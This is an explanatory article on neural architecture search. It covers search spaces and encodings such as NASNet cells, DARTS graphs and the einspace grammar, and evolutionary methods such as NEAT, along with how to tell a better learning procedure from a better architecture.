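# Neural Architecture Search and the Search for Better Learning Procedures

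## What does architecture search change, and what does it leave fixed?

Neural architecture search is the automatic design of a neural network's structure. A program proposes a structure, tests and scores it, and uses the score to choose the next one. The idea goes back to at least the late 1980s, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023). It drew little attention until *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) showed that a search could design image classifiers about as accurate as the best that people had built. By the time of the survey, researchers had published more than a thousand papers on the subject in two years.

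Almost all of this work searches over network structures and leaves the learning procedure fixed. This is easy to miss because a better structure and a better learning procedure both make the network more accurate.

### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a calculation made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its own numbers, called weights, applies a simple function such as setting negative values to zero, and passes the result on. In an image classifier, the first list holds pixel values and the last holds one score per class. The architecture is which operations the calculation contains and how they connect. A large network has millions or billions of weights, too many to choose by hand.

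Training chooses them. It usually starts from random weights and compares the network's outputs with correct answers in a dataset, and a loss function turns the mismatch into a single number. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w L(w)$$

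Here $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Suppose a network has one weight and predicts $w \cdot x$, where $w = 1$, the input $x$ is 2 and the right answer is 6. The prediction is 2, the squared error is 16, and the gradient is −16. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 2.6, the prediction becomes 5.2, and the squared error drops to 0.64.

In practice, training repeats this step many thousands of times on small batches of examples, and it rarely uses the bare formula. Momentum methods step along a running average of past gradients. AdamW, a standard choice, also scales each weight's step according to how large its recent gradients have been. The update rule is the formula or program that turns gradients into weight changes. The update rule, the loss, the starting weights and the learning rate schedule together make up the learning procedure,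 which is everything that turns data into a trained model.

A big network can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore split their data three ways. Architecture search uses the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to score architectures and guide the search, and the test set to measure how good the final choice is (Dong and Yang, 2020). CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. *NAS-Bench-201*, Dong and Yang's public table of results for every architecture in a small search space, uses 25,000 of them for training, 25,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Zoph and Le split the same 50,000 non-test images into 45,000 for training and 5,000 for validation.

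The third set matters more here than in ordinary machine learning because a search compares so many candidates. On 5,000 validation images, a network with a true accuracy of 95% will typically score about 0.3 percentage points too high or too low by chance. A search that keeps the best of several thousand candidates will tend to keep one that scored too high. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) explains that the makers of NAS-Bench-101, an earlier table covering 423,624 networks, therefore recommend using only validation accuracy during the search and leaving test accuracy for the final report.

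### The three parts of a search

The earlier survey *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divided the subject into three parts, and most later writers have kept the division. The search space is the set of architectures the program can propose. The search strategy is the method for choosing which one to try next. Performance estimation is the scoring of a candidate, most simply by training it fully and measuring its accuracy on validation data. Shorter training or less data reduces the computation needed for scoring, but Elsken and colleagues warn that the ranking of candidates can change dramatically when the shortcut differs too much from full training. The division does not suit searches where all candidates share one set of weights because, as White and colleagues point out, strategy and scoring then merge.

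White and colleagues give the basic definition as follows. Given a search space $\mathcal{A}$, a dataset, a training pipeline and a budget of time or computing, find the architecture $a$ in $\mathcal{A}$ that reaches the highest validation accuracy when that pipeline trains it on that dataset. A common way to write the problem is

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

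The right-hand side is the inner loop, which trains the weights of one architecture. The left-hand side is the outer loop, which chooses among architectures by the validation loss they reach after training. The training pipeline is fixed, like the dataset. In practice, the inner loop returns whatever weights the pipeline reaches in the time allowed, not the exact minimum $w^*(a)$, so each score depends on both the architecture and the learning procedure.

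A toy case shows one turn of the loop. Suppose that a classifier for small photographs has two open positions, and that each can hold one of three layer types: a 3×3 convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the image; a 5×5 convolution, which does the same with a larger grid; or pooling, which averages neighbouring values and has no weights. That makes a search space of 3 × 3 = 9 architectures. With invented scores, a turn might run like this:

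1. The strategy proposes pooling followed by a 3×3 convolution, and the program builds that network with random weights.
2. The inner loop trains it on the training images, using a fixed recipe (say, gradient descent with momentum for 50 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the data).
3. The program measures its accuracy on the validation images and gets 71%.
4. The strategy adds the score to its record. An earlier candidate with pooling in both positions scored 58%, so convolutions look promising, and the next proposal has a 3×3 convolution in each position.

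In basic architecture search, the program discards each candidate's trained weights and keeps only its score for the rest of the search. The next candidate starts from random weights. When the budget runs out, the program returns the candidate with the best validation score, and the researcher measures it once on the test set.

With nine candidates it would be simpler to train them all. Dong and Yang did this for a space in which a small repeated block has six connections with five possible operations on each, which gives $5^6$ = 15,625 architectures. But some common spaces contain more than $10^{20}$ architectures, so the search strategy has to choose which ones to try. It may make small random changes to the best candidates so far, as evolutionary searches do, or represent the choices as continuous numbers and follow a gradient. Zoph and Le used a second, smaller network, called the controller,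 to write out each architecture as a string of choices. They trained each proposed network for 50 epochs, computed a reward from its validation accuracy, and adjusted the controller to make high-reward strings more probable. After 12,800 architectures they took the best one, tuned its learning rate and a few other training settings, and measured it on the test set. The lowest test error they reported was 3.65%. The search used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks, or roughly 17,000 to 22,000 GPU-days (one graphics processor running for one day).

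### What else an outer loop could change

Besides the network's structure, an outer loop could change the initial weights or the update rule used in training.

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) learns a network's starting weights and keeps its architecture fixed. An outer loop draws many small tasks, trains the network for one or a few gradient steps on each, measures the error on fresh data from the same task, and adjusts the shared starting weights to reduce that error. The inner loop is still plain gradient descent. Other methods go further and learn the update rule itself. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) surveys these methods, in which the learned part ranges from a single step size to a neural network that takes the gradient as input and outputs the change to each weight.

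| | Ordinary architecture search | Learned starting weights | Learned update rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structure** | **searched** | fixed by hand | fixed by hand |
| **Starting weights** | random | **learned** | usually random |
| **Update rule** | hand-written, the same for all | hand-written | **learned** |

Dong and Yang varied the architecture across the 15,625 networks in their table but trained them all with the same main recipe: gradient descent with Nesterov momentum (a common variant of momentum), a learning rate that fell from 0.1 to zero along a cosine curve, batches of 256 images, and 200 epochs. They took these settings from earlier literature. They had good reason to use one recipe, because otherwise a comparison of two architectures would also be a comparison of two recipes.

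Using one fixed training recipe can lead an architecture search to reject a good network. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) took a standard image classifier and, in its last block, changed the stride, which is how far a convolution's grid moves at each step. Under plain Nesterov momentum, the original network had a test error of 3.76% and the altered one 7.26%. When the learning rate instead rose gradually over the first thousand steps, the errors were 3.80% and 3.78%. The altered stride had made early training unstable, and the gradual increase fixed this. Dahl and colleagues offer the result as evidence that the ranking of update rules depends on the architecture. An architecture search using the first recipe would have discarded the altered network, with no way to discover that the recipe was at fault.

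An architecture search finds structures that suit the training procedure it was given, and gains that come from the procedure can easily be credited to the architecture. Dahl and colleagues mention EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers that its designers presented in 2019 as an advance in modelling. Later work traced most of the gain to better training. Elsken and colleagues had already suggested that improvements in training schedules, data augmentation (altering training images to get more variety) and similar ingredients might affect reported results more than the searched architectures do.

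Some searches also change the training recipe. A few evolutionary searches vary the learning rate along with the structure. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a system in which a large language model proposes a training recipe with each architecture, including the update rule, learning rate, schedule and number of epochs. A conventional search then refines the best design and may rescale its learning rate by a factor between 0.25 and 4, with the rest of the recipe fixed. Jeong and colleagues ran separate controls for changes to the architecture and the recipe, and found that the gains came mainly from the architecture. Choosing settings for each network is also a smaller change than finding a new learning procedure.

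Meta-learning is the broader term for improving the learning procedure itself. Hospedales and colleagues describe it as improving a learning algorithm over many episodes of learning, whereas ordinary machine learning improves a model's predictions over many examples. Some definitions include architecture search and others exclude most of it. In *AI-GAs*, an essay on algorithms that would themselves produce general AI, Clune (2019) treats learning architectures and learning the learning algorithms as separate lines of research, but acknowledges that the boundary is loose. For instance, a module that shifts or rotates images inside a network could be part of its structure, or a recurrent network could learn to do the same job without a structural change. Dahl and colleagues have the same difficulty classifying batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values using the statistics of the current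 batch of examples. It could reasonably count as part of either the model or its training.

### What would count as a better learning procedure

Because the border between architecture and learning procedure is loose, the claim that a search has found a better way of learning needs a fairly strict test. A reasonable test is whether the new procedure beats well-tuned standard training on tasks the search never used, with equal data and computing. Both procedures should train the same architectures, because otherwise the gain may come from the architecture.

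Testing on new tasks guards against what Hospedales and colleagues call meta-overfitting, in which knowledge learned on the source tasks fails to carry over to others, a particular danger when there are few source tasks. Finn and colleagues evaluate their method on tasks held out from meta-training for this reason. Dahl and colleagues point out that a researcher who tries a thousand methods on a handful of tasks, and keeps the one that works "without much tuning", may simply have hidden the tuning. This does no harm, they add, if the method also works on new tasks. An automated search does the same thing on a larger scale, so the method it finds should also be tested on new tasks.

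Comparing two training procedures with equal computing is hard because their training curves often cross, and some update rules make better steps that each take longer. Dahl and colleagues chose to measure how long a procedure takes, on fixed hardware, to reach a set validation target. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, uses this measure.

A new method's measured advantage also depends on how the baseline was tuned. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW twice with the same budget of 20 trials, drawing settings once from a narrow range and once from a broad one, both of which looked sensible beforehand. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, the typical error of one standard classifier was 23.3% with the narrow range and 24.3% with the broad one. A researcher who used the broad range for the baseline could unknowingly overstate a new method's advantage by a full percentage point.

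*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent AlgoPerf results, which show how much a training algorithm's settings can matter. Each of the thirteen entries had to train nine networks, for tasks including speech recognition and translation, with a single configuration. The winner was a version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule. Second place went to an entry nominally using AdEMAMix, a newer rule that adds a slow-moving average of past gradients. Its settings phased that average in over 500,000 steps, but the training runs lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the average was barely used. The entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW, and it scored 0.52. A version that really used the slow average scored 0.25 and finished twelfth.

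AlgoPerf controls computing and tuning tightly, but it is weaker at testing procedures on new tasks. The first competition included six held-out tasks, generated only after the entries were final. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), the organisers proposed dropping these tasks because they took so much computing and engineering effort. That may be acceptable for procedures designed by people, but it would remove the most important check on procedures that a program has optimised on particular tasks.

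Searches over structure have produced good networks. Accuracy figures for these networks cannot show whether the same kind of search can also find a learning procedure that passes this test, or only better networks for the procedures people have already written.

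## How is a network's structure written down so that a search can change it?

An architecture search edits a short description of a network, called an encoding, rather than the network itself. Separate code then builds the network for the inner loop to train. A new encoding comes either from a mutation, which is a small random change to an existing one, or from a program that writes one from scratch. The choice of encoding determines which networks a search can reach, which networks are one small change apart, and how often a random encoding produces a particular kind of network.

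### Strings of choices

The simplest encoding is a list of fixed length. *Debiased One-shot NAS via Density-aware Sampling* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses this encoding for networks with eight layers and three options for each layer, so a candidate is a list of eight entries and the space holds $3^8$ = 6,561 networks. A mutation replaces one entry. Every list gives a working network, but the encoding can't represent a network with nine layers, or one in which layer 2 also feeds layer 6.

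Zoph and Le described networks as strings of varying length. Their controller is a recurrent network, which works in steps and takes its previous output as input to the next step. For each convolutional layer, it outputs the height and width of the filters, which are the layer's grids of weights (1, 3, 5 or 7 for each dimension), then the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and in some runs the stride. Without strides, there are 64 possible layers, so a 15-layer network has $64^{15}$, or about $10^{27}$, possible strings. The search began with six layers and allowed two more after every 1,600 networks.

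At each step the controller computes a probability for every option, and the program draws one at random. The accuracy of the finished network has no gradient with respect to the controller's weights, because discrete draws lie in between. Zoph and Le got around this with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule from 1992, which estimates the gradient of the expected reward $J$ as

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_{k,t}\mid a_{k,1:t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

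Here $\theta$ stands for the controller's weights, $m$ for the number of networks in a batch, $a_{k,t}$ for the $t$-th choice in the string for network $k$, $R_k$ for that network's reward, and $b$ for a running average of earlier rewards. The reward was the cube of the highest validation accuracy in the last five epochs.

Suppose the controller gives each of the four filter heights a probability of 1/4 and draws 3, and the finished network reaches 90% accuracy. The reward is $0.9^3$ = 0.729, which is 0.029 above a running average of 0.70. The rule raises the controller's score for height 3 in proportion to 0.029 × 3/4 and lowers the score for each of the other three heights in proportion to 0.029 × 1/4. Every other choice in the string gets the same credit, including choices that did nothing for the accuracy. The search needs many samples to separate the useful choices from the rest, which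 is part of why it took so much computation.

A plain string describes a chain of layers. Many good networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past one or more later layers. To allow them, Zoph and Le had the controller output, at each layer, the probability of a connection from each earlier layer. A 15-layer network has 105 possible connections, which gives about $4 \times 10^{31}$ wiring patterns. Some of these patterns fail because a layer has no input, no later layer receives its output, or the outputs it combines differ in size. Zoph and Le added repair rules: a layer without an input receives the image, all unconnected outputs go to the final layer, and smaller inputs are padded with zeros to match larger ones. These rules make every string usable, and they are part of the encoding because they determine which network a badly wired string describes.

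### Cells built from pairwise combinations

A string that describes a whole network gets longer as the network gets deeper. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) searched only for a small block, the cell, and stacked copies of it. Human designers had been repeating blocks this way for years. Zoph and colleagues' search space, called the NASNet space, has a hand-made outer skeleton with two types of cell: normal cells, which keep the image the same size, and reduction cells, which halve its height and width. All normal cells share one structure and all reduction cells share another, though each copy has its own weights. People choose how many copies and filters to use.

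This reduced the computation the search needed and let its result be reused on another dataset. The search took 500 graphics processors four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. Zoph and colleagues estimated that this was about a seventh of the computation used by the earlier search, after allowing for faster hardware. They found the cells on CIFAR-10, stacked more of them, and trained the larger network from scratch on ImageNet. It reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 percentage points above the best human design published at the time, with 28% less computation.

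Inside a cell, the original search space offered thirteen operations and a choice between adding two results and concatenating them side by side. *Progressive Neural Architecture Search* (2017) reports that the controller never chose to concatenate, so its version always adds, and it cuts the list to eight operations. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) also always adds and uses eight operations: identity, which passes values on unchanged; 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 separable convolutions, which need less computation and filter each channel separately before mixing channels; a 3×3 dilated separable convolution, whose grid has gaps in it; a 1×7 convolution followed by a 7×1 one; and 3×3 average and maximum pooling.

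A cell starts with two arrays of numbers, the outputs of the two cells before it. Real and colleagues call them hidden states 0 and 1. A pairwise combination applies an operation to each of two existing states and adds the results to make a new state. The two states may be the same, and so may the two operations. After five combinations, the cell concatenates all the states that no combination has used and outputs the result.

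The first combination can choose from two states, the next from three, and so on up to six. Each combination chooses two inputs and two operations, so the number of descriptions per cell is

$$(2\times3\times4\times5\times6)^2 \times 8^{10} \approx 5.6\times10^{14}$$

A candidate needs a normal cell and a reduction cell, so there are about $3 \times 10^{29}$ descriptions of the pair. Many of these describe the same network, because swapping the two halves of a combination changes nothing. A cell with one combination has 256 descriptions, but only 136 of the resulting cells are different. *Progressive Neural Architecture Search* estimates that the $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ descriptions of a full cell reduce to about $10^{12}$ different cells. Published sizes for the original space with thirteen operations range from $10^{28}$, in the same paper, to $10^{35}$, from White and colleagues, so these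 figures are best taken as rough.

The table shows a cell with three combinations and how it changes when the two main mutations that Real and colleagues used are applied one after the other.

| | Original cell | After re-routing one input | After also swapping one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 2** | 3×3 separable convolution of 0, plus identity of 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| **State 3** | maximum pooling of 2, plus 5×5 separable convolution of 0 | unchanged | **3×3 dilated convolution of 2**, plus 5×5 separable convolution of 0 |
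| **State 4** | 3×3 separable convolution of 2, plus average pooling of 1 | **3×3 separable convolution of 3**, plus average pooling of 1 | unchanged |
| **Output** | 3 and 4, concatenated | 4 alone | 4 alone |

The hidden state mutation changes which state an input comes from. The program picks the normal or the reduction cell at random, then one of its combinations, then one of the two inputs, and connects that input to a different state that doesn't create a loop. After the change in the table, for example, state 3 can no longer take state 4 as an input, because state 4 depends on state 3. The op mutation picks an input in the same way but replaces the operation applied to it with a random one from the list.

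In the example, the re-routing changed a single number, from 2 to 3. Another combination now uses state 3, so state 3 drops out of the cell's output, which becomes half as wide. The longest path through the cell grows from two combinations to three. The operation swap does not change the wiring. Either change appears in every copy of the cell. Real and colleagues searched with nine normal cells in each network, so one mutation of the normal cell changed the network in nine places.

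The full space has two cells of five combinations each, which gives 20 places for an operation. Each operation can be swapped for seven alternatives, making 140 possible swaps, and re-routing an input to another earlier state gives 60 more. Each description therefore has about 200 neighbours, and any two descriptions are at most 40 mutations apart, so the space is easy to explore in small steps.

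The cell encoding cannot alter the skeleton. *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (2022) cites earlier work in which Yang and colleagues found that, in a closely related cell space, the hand-made skeleton mattered more than the searched cells. The encoding is also limited by its list of operations. Zoph and colleagues chose operations common in convolutional networks, so no sequence of mutations leads to a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, which relies on attention instead of convolution.

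### Graphs with labels

Real and colleagues describe the same cell as a small directed graph, in which each node is a hidden state and each edge is labeled with an operation. *DARTS* (2018) uses a cell of this sort with two input nodes and four intermediate nodes. Each intermediate node has two incoming edges, and each edge can take one of seven operations. That gives about $10^9$ graphs per cell and $10^{18}$ for a pair of cells.

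Labels can also go on the nodes. Zoph and Le labelled nodes in their search for a recurrent cell, the block that a recurrent network applies at every step of a text. They fixed the shape of a tree and had the controller label each node with a way of combining two inputs, such as adding or multiplying them, and a simple function to apply to the result. Their worked example has two leaves, and their experiments used eight. Labelling the nodes suits a tree like this because its shape is fixed and the interesting choice is what each node does.

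A program usually stores a graph as a square table of which node feeds which, together with a list of labels. If the nodes are numbered and arrows may run only from lower to higher numbers, loops cannot occur, and a graph of $n$ nodes has $n(n-1)/2$ possible arrows. A search can then add a skip connection by changing one entry. But the table adds a source of duplicates, because renumbering the nodes can change the table without changing the network. NEAT, an evolutionary method from 2002, avoids a table of fixed size by building the network one connection at a time.

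*DARTS* also includes a zero operation, which stands for a missing connection, so the labels describe the wiring too. The cell has 14 possible arrows, each with one of eight labels, and the encoding is again a list of fixed length. A program can therefore replace each label with a set of continuous numbers, one for each operation, and adjust them by gradient descent.

### Grammars

Graph encodings of cells let a search change the wiring, but people still choose the skeleton and the operations. In *einspace*, Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024) argue that architecture search did not bring about the move from convolutional networks to transformers because its search spaces were too narrow. They instead define the space with a grammar, a set of rules for rewriting symbols, like the rule in linguistics that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Grammars have a long history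 in network design. *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* cites a 1990 paper in which Hiroaki Kitano used a genetic algorithm with a "graph generation system" to design networks.

The einspace grammar is short:

- S → M M, or B M A, or P M R
- M → M M, or B M A, or P M R, or C
- B → clone, or group
- A → matmul, or add, or concat
- P → identity, or im2col, or permute
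- R → identity, or col2im, or permute
- C → identity, or linear, or norm, or relu, or softmax, or pos-enc

S is the starting symbol and M stands for a module, a part of the network with one input and one output. B splits the data into branches and A merges them again. P and R rearrange the data without changing the values, and C is a single calculation. The operation im2col cuts an image into small patches and lines them up, and col2im arranges the results as an image again, so im2col, a linear layer and col2im together make a convolution. Ericsson and colleagues derive an ordinary convolutional block with a skip connection as follows:

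1. S becomes B M A, with B as clone and A as add. The data now runs along two branches whose results the block will add together.
2. The M of one branch becomes M M. The left-hand M becomes P M R, which turns into im2col, linear and col2im.
3. The right-hand M becomes another M M, which turns into norm (a rescaling) and relu (which sets negative values to zero or close to it).
4. The M of the other branch becomes C and then identity, which is the skip connection.

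A tree records these steps and serves as the network's encoding. With matrix multiplication and softmax, the same rules can also build a transformer's attention.

A random sequence of rules could easily produce a network whose parts do not fit together. To prevent this, Ericsson and colleagues attach three pieces of information to each symbol: the shape of the data, whether it is currently an image or a sequence, and the number of branches. The program chooses only from rules that match this information and backtracks when none is left. They also had to keep the trees from growing forever. M becomes C, which ends that part of the tree, with probability 0.32, and each of the other three rules has probability 0.227. On average, each M produces about 0.98 new Ms, so growth dies out. If the stopping probability were below about 0.31, the average would exceed one and some networks would never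 be finished.

A mutation regenerates everything beneath a randomly chosen node in the tree. This changes a single operation if the node is near the tips, or most of the network if it is near the root. One kind of mutation can therefore alter both the details and the overall structure, which the NASNet mutations cannot do.

Ericsson and colleagues tested einspace on eight classification tasks, including text, chess positions and unusual image problems. The best networks from random search in einspace averaged 59.8% accuracy, against 80.4% for random search in the much narrower *DARTS* space. Most networks in einspace are poor, whereas almost any network in the *DARTS* space is a reasonable image classifier. An evolutionary search in einspace that started from ResNet-18, a standard human-designed convolutional network, improved on ResNet-18 on all eight tasks and raised the average from 72.6%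 to 78.2%.

The breadth of einspace helped most on tasks poorly suited to convolutional networks. On the language task, an einspace search that started from a mixture of network families reached 97.9%, against 90.1% for random search in the *DARTS* space. On CIFARTile, an image task, the same search reached only 62.8%, against 90.7% for random *DARTS* networks.

The grammar has no rule for repeating a calculation over time, so it cannot express recurrent networks. Several trees can describe the same network, as in the other encodings. The space also has no largest network, which makes it hard to fit all its candidates into one shared set of weights, as many searches do to save compute. Jeong and colleagues add that a grammar moves the manual effort from designing architectures to designing the grammar. Týbl (2025), in *Universal Neural Architecture Space*, has since proposed another space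 that covers convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids, and reports that some of its networks beat strong hand-made designs under identical training.

### Program code

Every encoding so far needs code to turn it into a network, and the code itself can serve as the encoding. In *Neural Architecture Search as Program Transformation Exploration*, Turner, Crowley and O'Boyle express changes to a network, such as splitting a convolution into groups, in the same terms as the rewriting a compiler does to make programs run faster.

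Unrestricted code can express anything a computer can run, including recurrence, but small random edits explore it poorly. AutoML-Zero searched over programs made of basic mathematical operations and used several thousand processors for days to rediscover simple parts such as linear layers, according to Ericsson and colleagues. Language models can write sensible network code, but in *LLM-NAS* (2025) their unguided proposals clustered in a narrow region of the search space.

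Even then, going back from code to a shorter list can help. Jeong and colleagues take a network written as code and mark some of its parts as slots, each with several interchangeable alternatives. When they made every operation a slot, the space reached about $10^{90}$ configurations. They chose to use whole modules as slots instead, with at most 20 slots and eight alternatives in each, which limits the space to about $10^{18}$. The result is again a fixed-length list, like the eight-layer benchmark, except that a language model chose the entries for one particular task.

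### What an encoding makes likely

Two encodings can cover exactly the same networks and still lead a search to different ones, because the search draws descriptions, not networks. For example, of the 136 different one-combination cells, 120 have two descriptions each, while the 16 with identical halves have only one. A program that draws descriptions at random will therefore propose each symmetrical cell half as often as each of the others, even though nobody decided that symmetrical cells were worse.

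Mutations can also bias a search. Kunze, Templier and Wilson (2024, *Searching Search Spaces*) evolved small formulas stored as graphs and found that this representation and its mutations favour formulas that ignore some of their inputs. Even with a bonus for using all six inputs, the formula they judged best used only three.

The formulas in that work were part of an encoding. Kunze and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and evolved the weights of networks that control simulated robots. A direct encoding lists every weight, about 19,700 numbers for one of their networks. Their indirect encoding gives each neuron three coordinates and computes each weight from the coordinates of the two neurons it connects, which takes about 1,100 numbers. An outer search looked for the best formula for that calculation. On one robot that the outer search had used, the chosen formula scored 7,766 and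 the direct encoding 1,561. On another, the scores were 1,944 and 2,694. On two robots the search had not used, the formula scored clearly higher than the direct encoding on one and about the same on the other. So a search can improve an encoding, but the benefit varied a good deal from task to task.

In a grammar, the bias comes from the probabilities of the rules. Artykbayev, Rapp and colleagues (2026), in *IBUS*, drew 2,000 random networks from einspace and found that they rarely contained skip connections or convolutions, although the grammar can express both. A rough calculation from the published probabilities, ignoring the finer options and the shape checks, suggests why. To become a convolution by the direct route, an M has to turn into P M R, then into im2col, a single calculation, linear and col2im:

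$$0.227 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.32 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.0013$$

That is about one chance in 750, while the chance of becoming a bare relu is one in 19. A simple skip connection is about as rare as a convolution. Starting from ResNet-18 avoids the problem because the network already contains both, which is probably part of why it helped so much.

Artykbayev and colleagues build networks from the bottom up instead. Their method starts with a pool of basic operations. At each step it picks a type of module at random, fills it with blocks from the pool, checks that the parts fit together, and adds the result to the pool. Once a convolution has entered the pool, later steps can use it whole, whereas top-down sampling has to make the same series of unlikely choices each time. The pool can also start with pieces of ResNets, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers (image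 networks without convolution or attention), which the method combines into hybrids.

Random samples from the new method contained far more convolutions and skip connections. With the same evolutionary search and settings, the method beat einspace in mean accuracy on all seven tasks tested, by up to 13.7 percentage points. The comparison changes the search space as well as the sampling, so building upwards may not account for all of the gain.

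## How does evolutionary search find architectures?

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate architectures. In each cycle, it scores the candidates, copies some of the better ones, makes small random changes to the copies, and discards other candidates to make room. Because the changes are random, any improvement comes from choosing which candidates to copy and which to discard. Real and colleagues describe the method as "random search plus selection".

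### NEAT: growing structure and weights together

In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced NEAT, which evolves the connections and weights of small networks together, without gradient descent. They designed it for control problems, such as balancing two poles hinged to a moving cart, where an attempt can be scored as a whole but the right output at each moment is unknown.

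NEAT encodes a network as a list of connection genes. Each gene records which neuron the connection leaves, which neuron it enters, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an innovation number. Most mutations only alter weights, but two kinds change the structure:

- **Add connection** joins two neurons that had no connection and gives the new connection a random weight.
- **Add node** switches off an existing connection and puts a new neuron in its place. The connection into the new neuron gets a weight of 1, and the connection out of it gets the old weight. The network therefore behaves almost as it did before.

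NEAT also uses crossover, which builds a child from two parents. Crossover is hard for neural networks because the same network has many descriptions, since $n$ hidden neurons can be listed in $n!$ orders. For example, a network with hidden neurons A, B and C computes the same function if they are listed as C, B and A. If crossover takes the first neuron from the second list and the other two from the first, the child has C, B and C, and A is lost.

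Stanley and Miikkulainen solved this by numbering the mutations. Whenever a mutation creates a gene, a global counter gives it the next innovation number, and every copy of the gene keeps that number. If the same change happens twice in one generation, both genes get the same number. Genes with the same number therefore always describe the same connection, so the program can line up the parents without analysing their structure.

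In the example below, both parents descend from a network with inputs 1, 2 and 3, output 4 and a hidden neuron 5. Parent A then gained a connection from input 1 to neuron 5, and parent B gained neuron 6 in the connection from neuron 5 to output 4.

| Innovation number | Connection | Parent A | Parent B | Child, if B is fitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 4 | on | on | on, weight from A or B |
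| 2 | 2 → 4 | off | off | probably off |
| 3 | 3 → 4 | on | on | on, weight from A or B |
| 4 | 2 → 5 | on | on | on, weight from A or B |
| 5 | 5 → 4 | on | off | probably off |
| 6 | 1 → 5 | on | absent | absent |
| 7 | 5 → 6 | absent | on | on, weight from B |
| 8 | 6 → 4 | absent | on | on, weight from B |

The child takes shared genes from either parent at random and unshared genes from the fitter one. A gene that is off in either parent has a 75% chance of being off in the child.

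New structure usually makes a network worse at first, because the weights around it need several generations of mutation to adjust. In open competition, most new structures would disappear before then. NEAT therefore divides the population into species of similar networks, which compete mainly among themselves. It measures how different two networks are by

$$\delta = \frac{c_1 E}{N} + \frac{c_2 D}{N} + c_3 \overline{W}$$

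$E$ counts the unshared genes numbered higher than any gene in the other network, $D$ counts the other unshared genes, and $\overline{W}$ is the average weight difference between shared genes. $N$ is the number of genes in the larger network, or 1 when both have fewer than 20. In most experiments, Stanley and Miikkulainen set $c_1$ and $c_2$ to 1 and $c_3$ to 0.4, and put a network into a species if it was within a distance of 3.0 from one representative member. If the representative is the common ancestor in the example, Parent A is at distance 1 and Parent B at distance 2, plus a little for weight differences, so both join its species. After a couple more structural mutations, B's line would start a new species.

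Each network's fitness is divided by the size of its species, so a species gets children in proportion to its average fitness. Suppose 140 networks form a species with an average fitness of 10, and another 10 networks form a new species with an average of 4. The next 150 children are split in the ratio 10 to 4, so the large species gets about 107 and the new one gets about 43. The new species grows about fourfold even though its members are much less fit, which gives evolution time to tune their weights.

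NEAT starts every network with no hidden neurons, so the search has few weights to set at first, and it adds more only when they help. It needed about 3,600 trial networks to solve the easier version of the pole-balancing task. The best earlier method, ESP, which evolves weights in a fixed structure, needed about 3,800, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a harder version, in which the network is not given the speeds of the cart and poles, NEAT needed 33,184 trials and ESP 169,466. Most of this gap came from ESP getting stuck and restarting about four times per solution. When Stanley and Miikkulainen left out the restarts, the two methods progressed at similar rates.

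They also removed parts of NEAT one at a time and reran the easier task. With a fixed layer of ten hidden neurons instead of growth, the search failed in 80% of runs. Without species, it failed in 25%. Starting from random structures instead of minimal ones made it more than six times slower. Removing crossover did the least damage, as the search never failed and needed 5,557 trials. Even without crossover, NEAT needs innovation numbers to sort networks into species.

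Researchers still use these ideas. *Seq103* (2026), for example, combines gradual growth and historical markings in a search for compact networks that process sequences.

### Evolving the structure, training the weights

Mutation is a poor way to set a large number of weights. Miikkulainen, Liang and colleagues note in *Evolving Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that this has generally limited methods like NEAT to fairly small networks. A gradient gives the direction in which to adjust every weight at once, and tasks like image classification provide the correct answers needed to compute it. Later searches therefore evolve the structure in an outer loop and train the weights by gradient descent.

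An early version of this, Backprop NEAT, keeps NEAT's mutations and crossover but trains each network's weights. David Ha published one such experiment as a blog post in 2016. *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*, a chapter of a textbook that Ha co-wrote, calls the general idea the grandfather of modern architecture search. In the experiment, the fitness was

$$f = -E\sqrt{1 + rc}$$

where $E$ is the error after training, $c$ the number of connections and $r$ a constant that sets how strongly size counts against a network. The square root makes a fifth connection cost more than a fifty-first.

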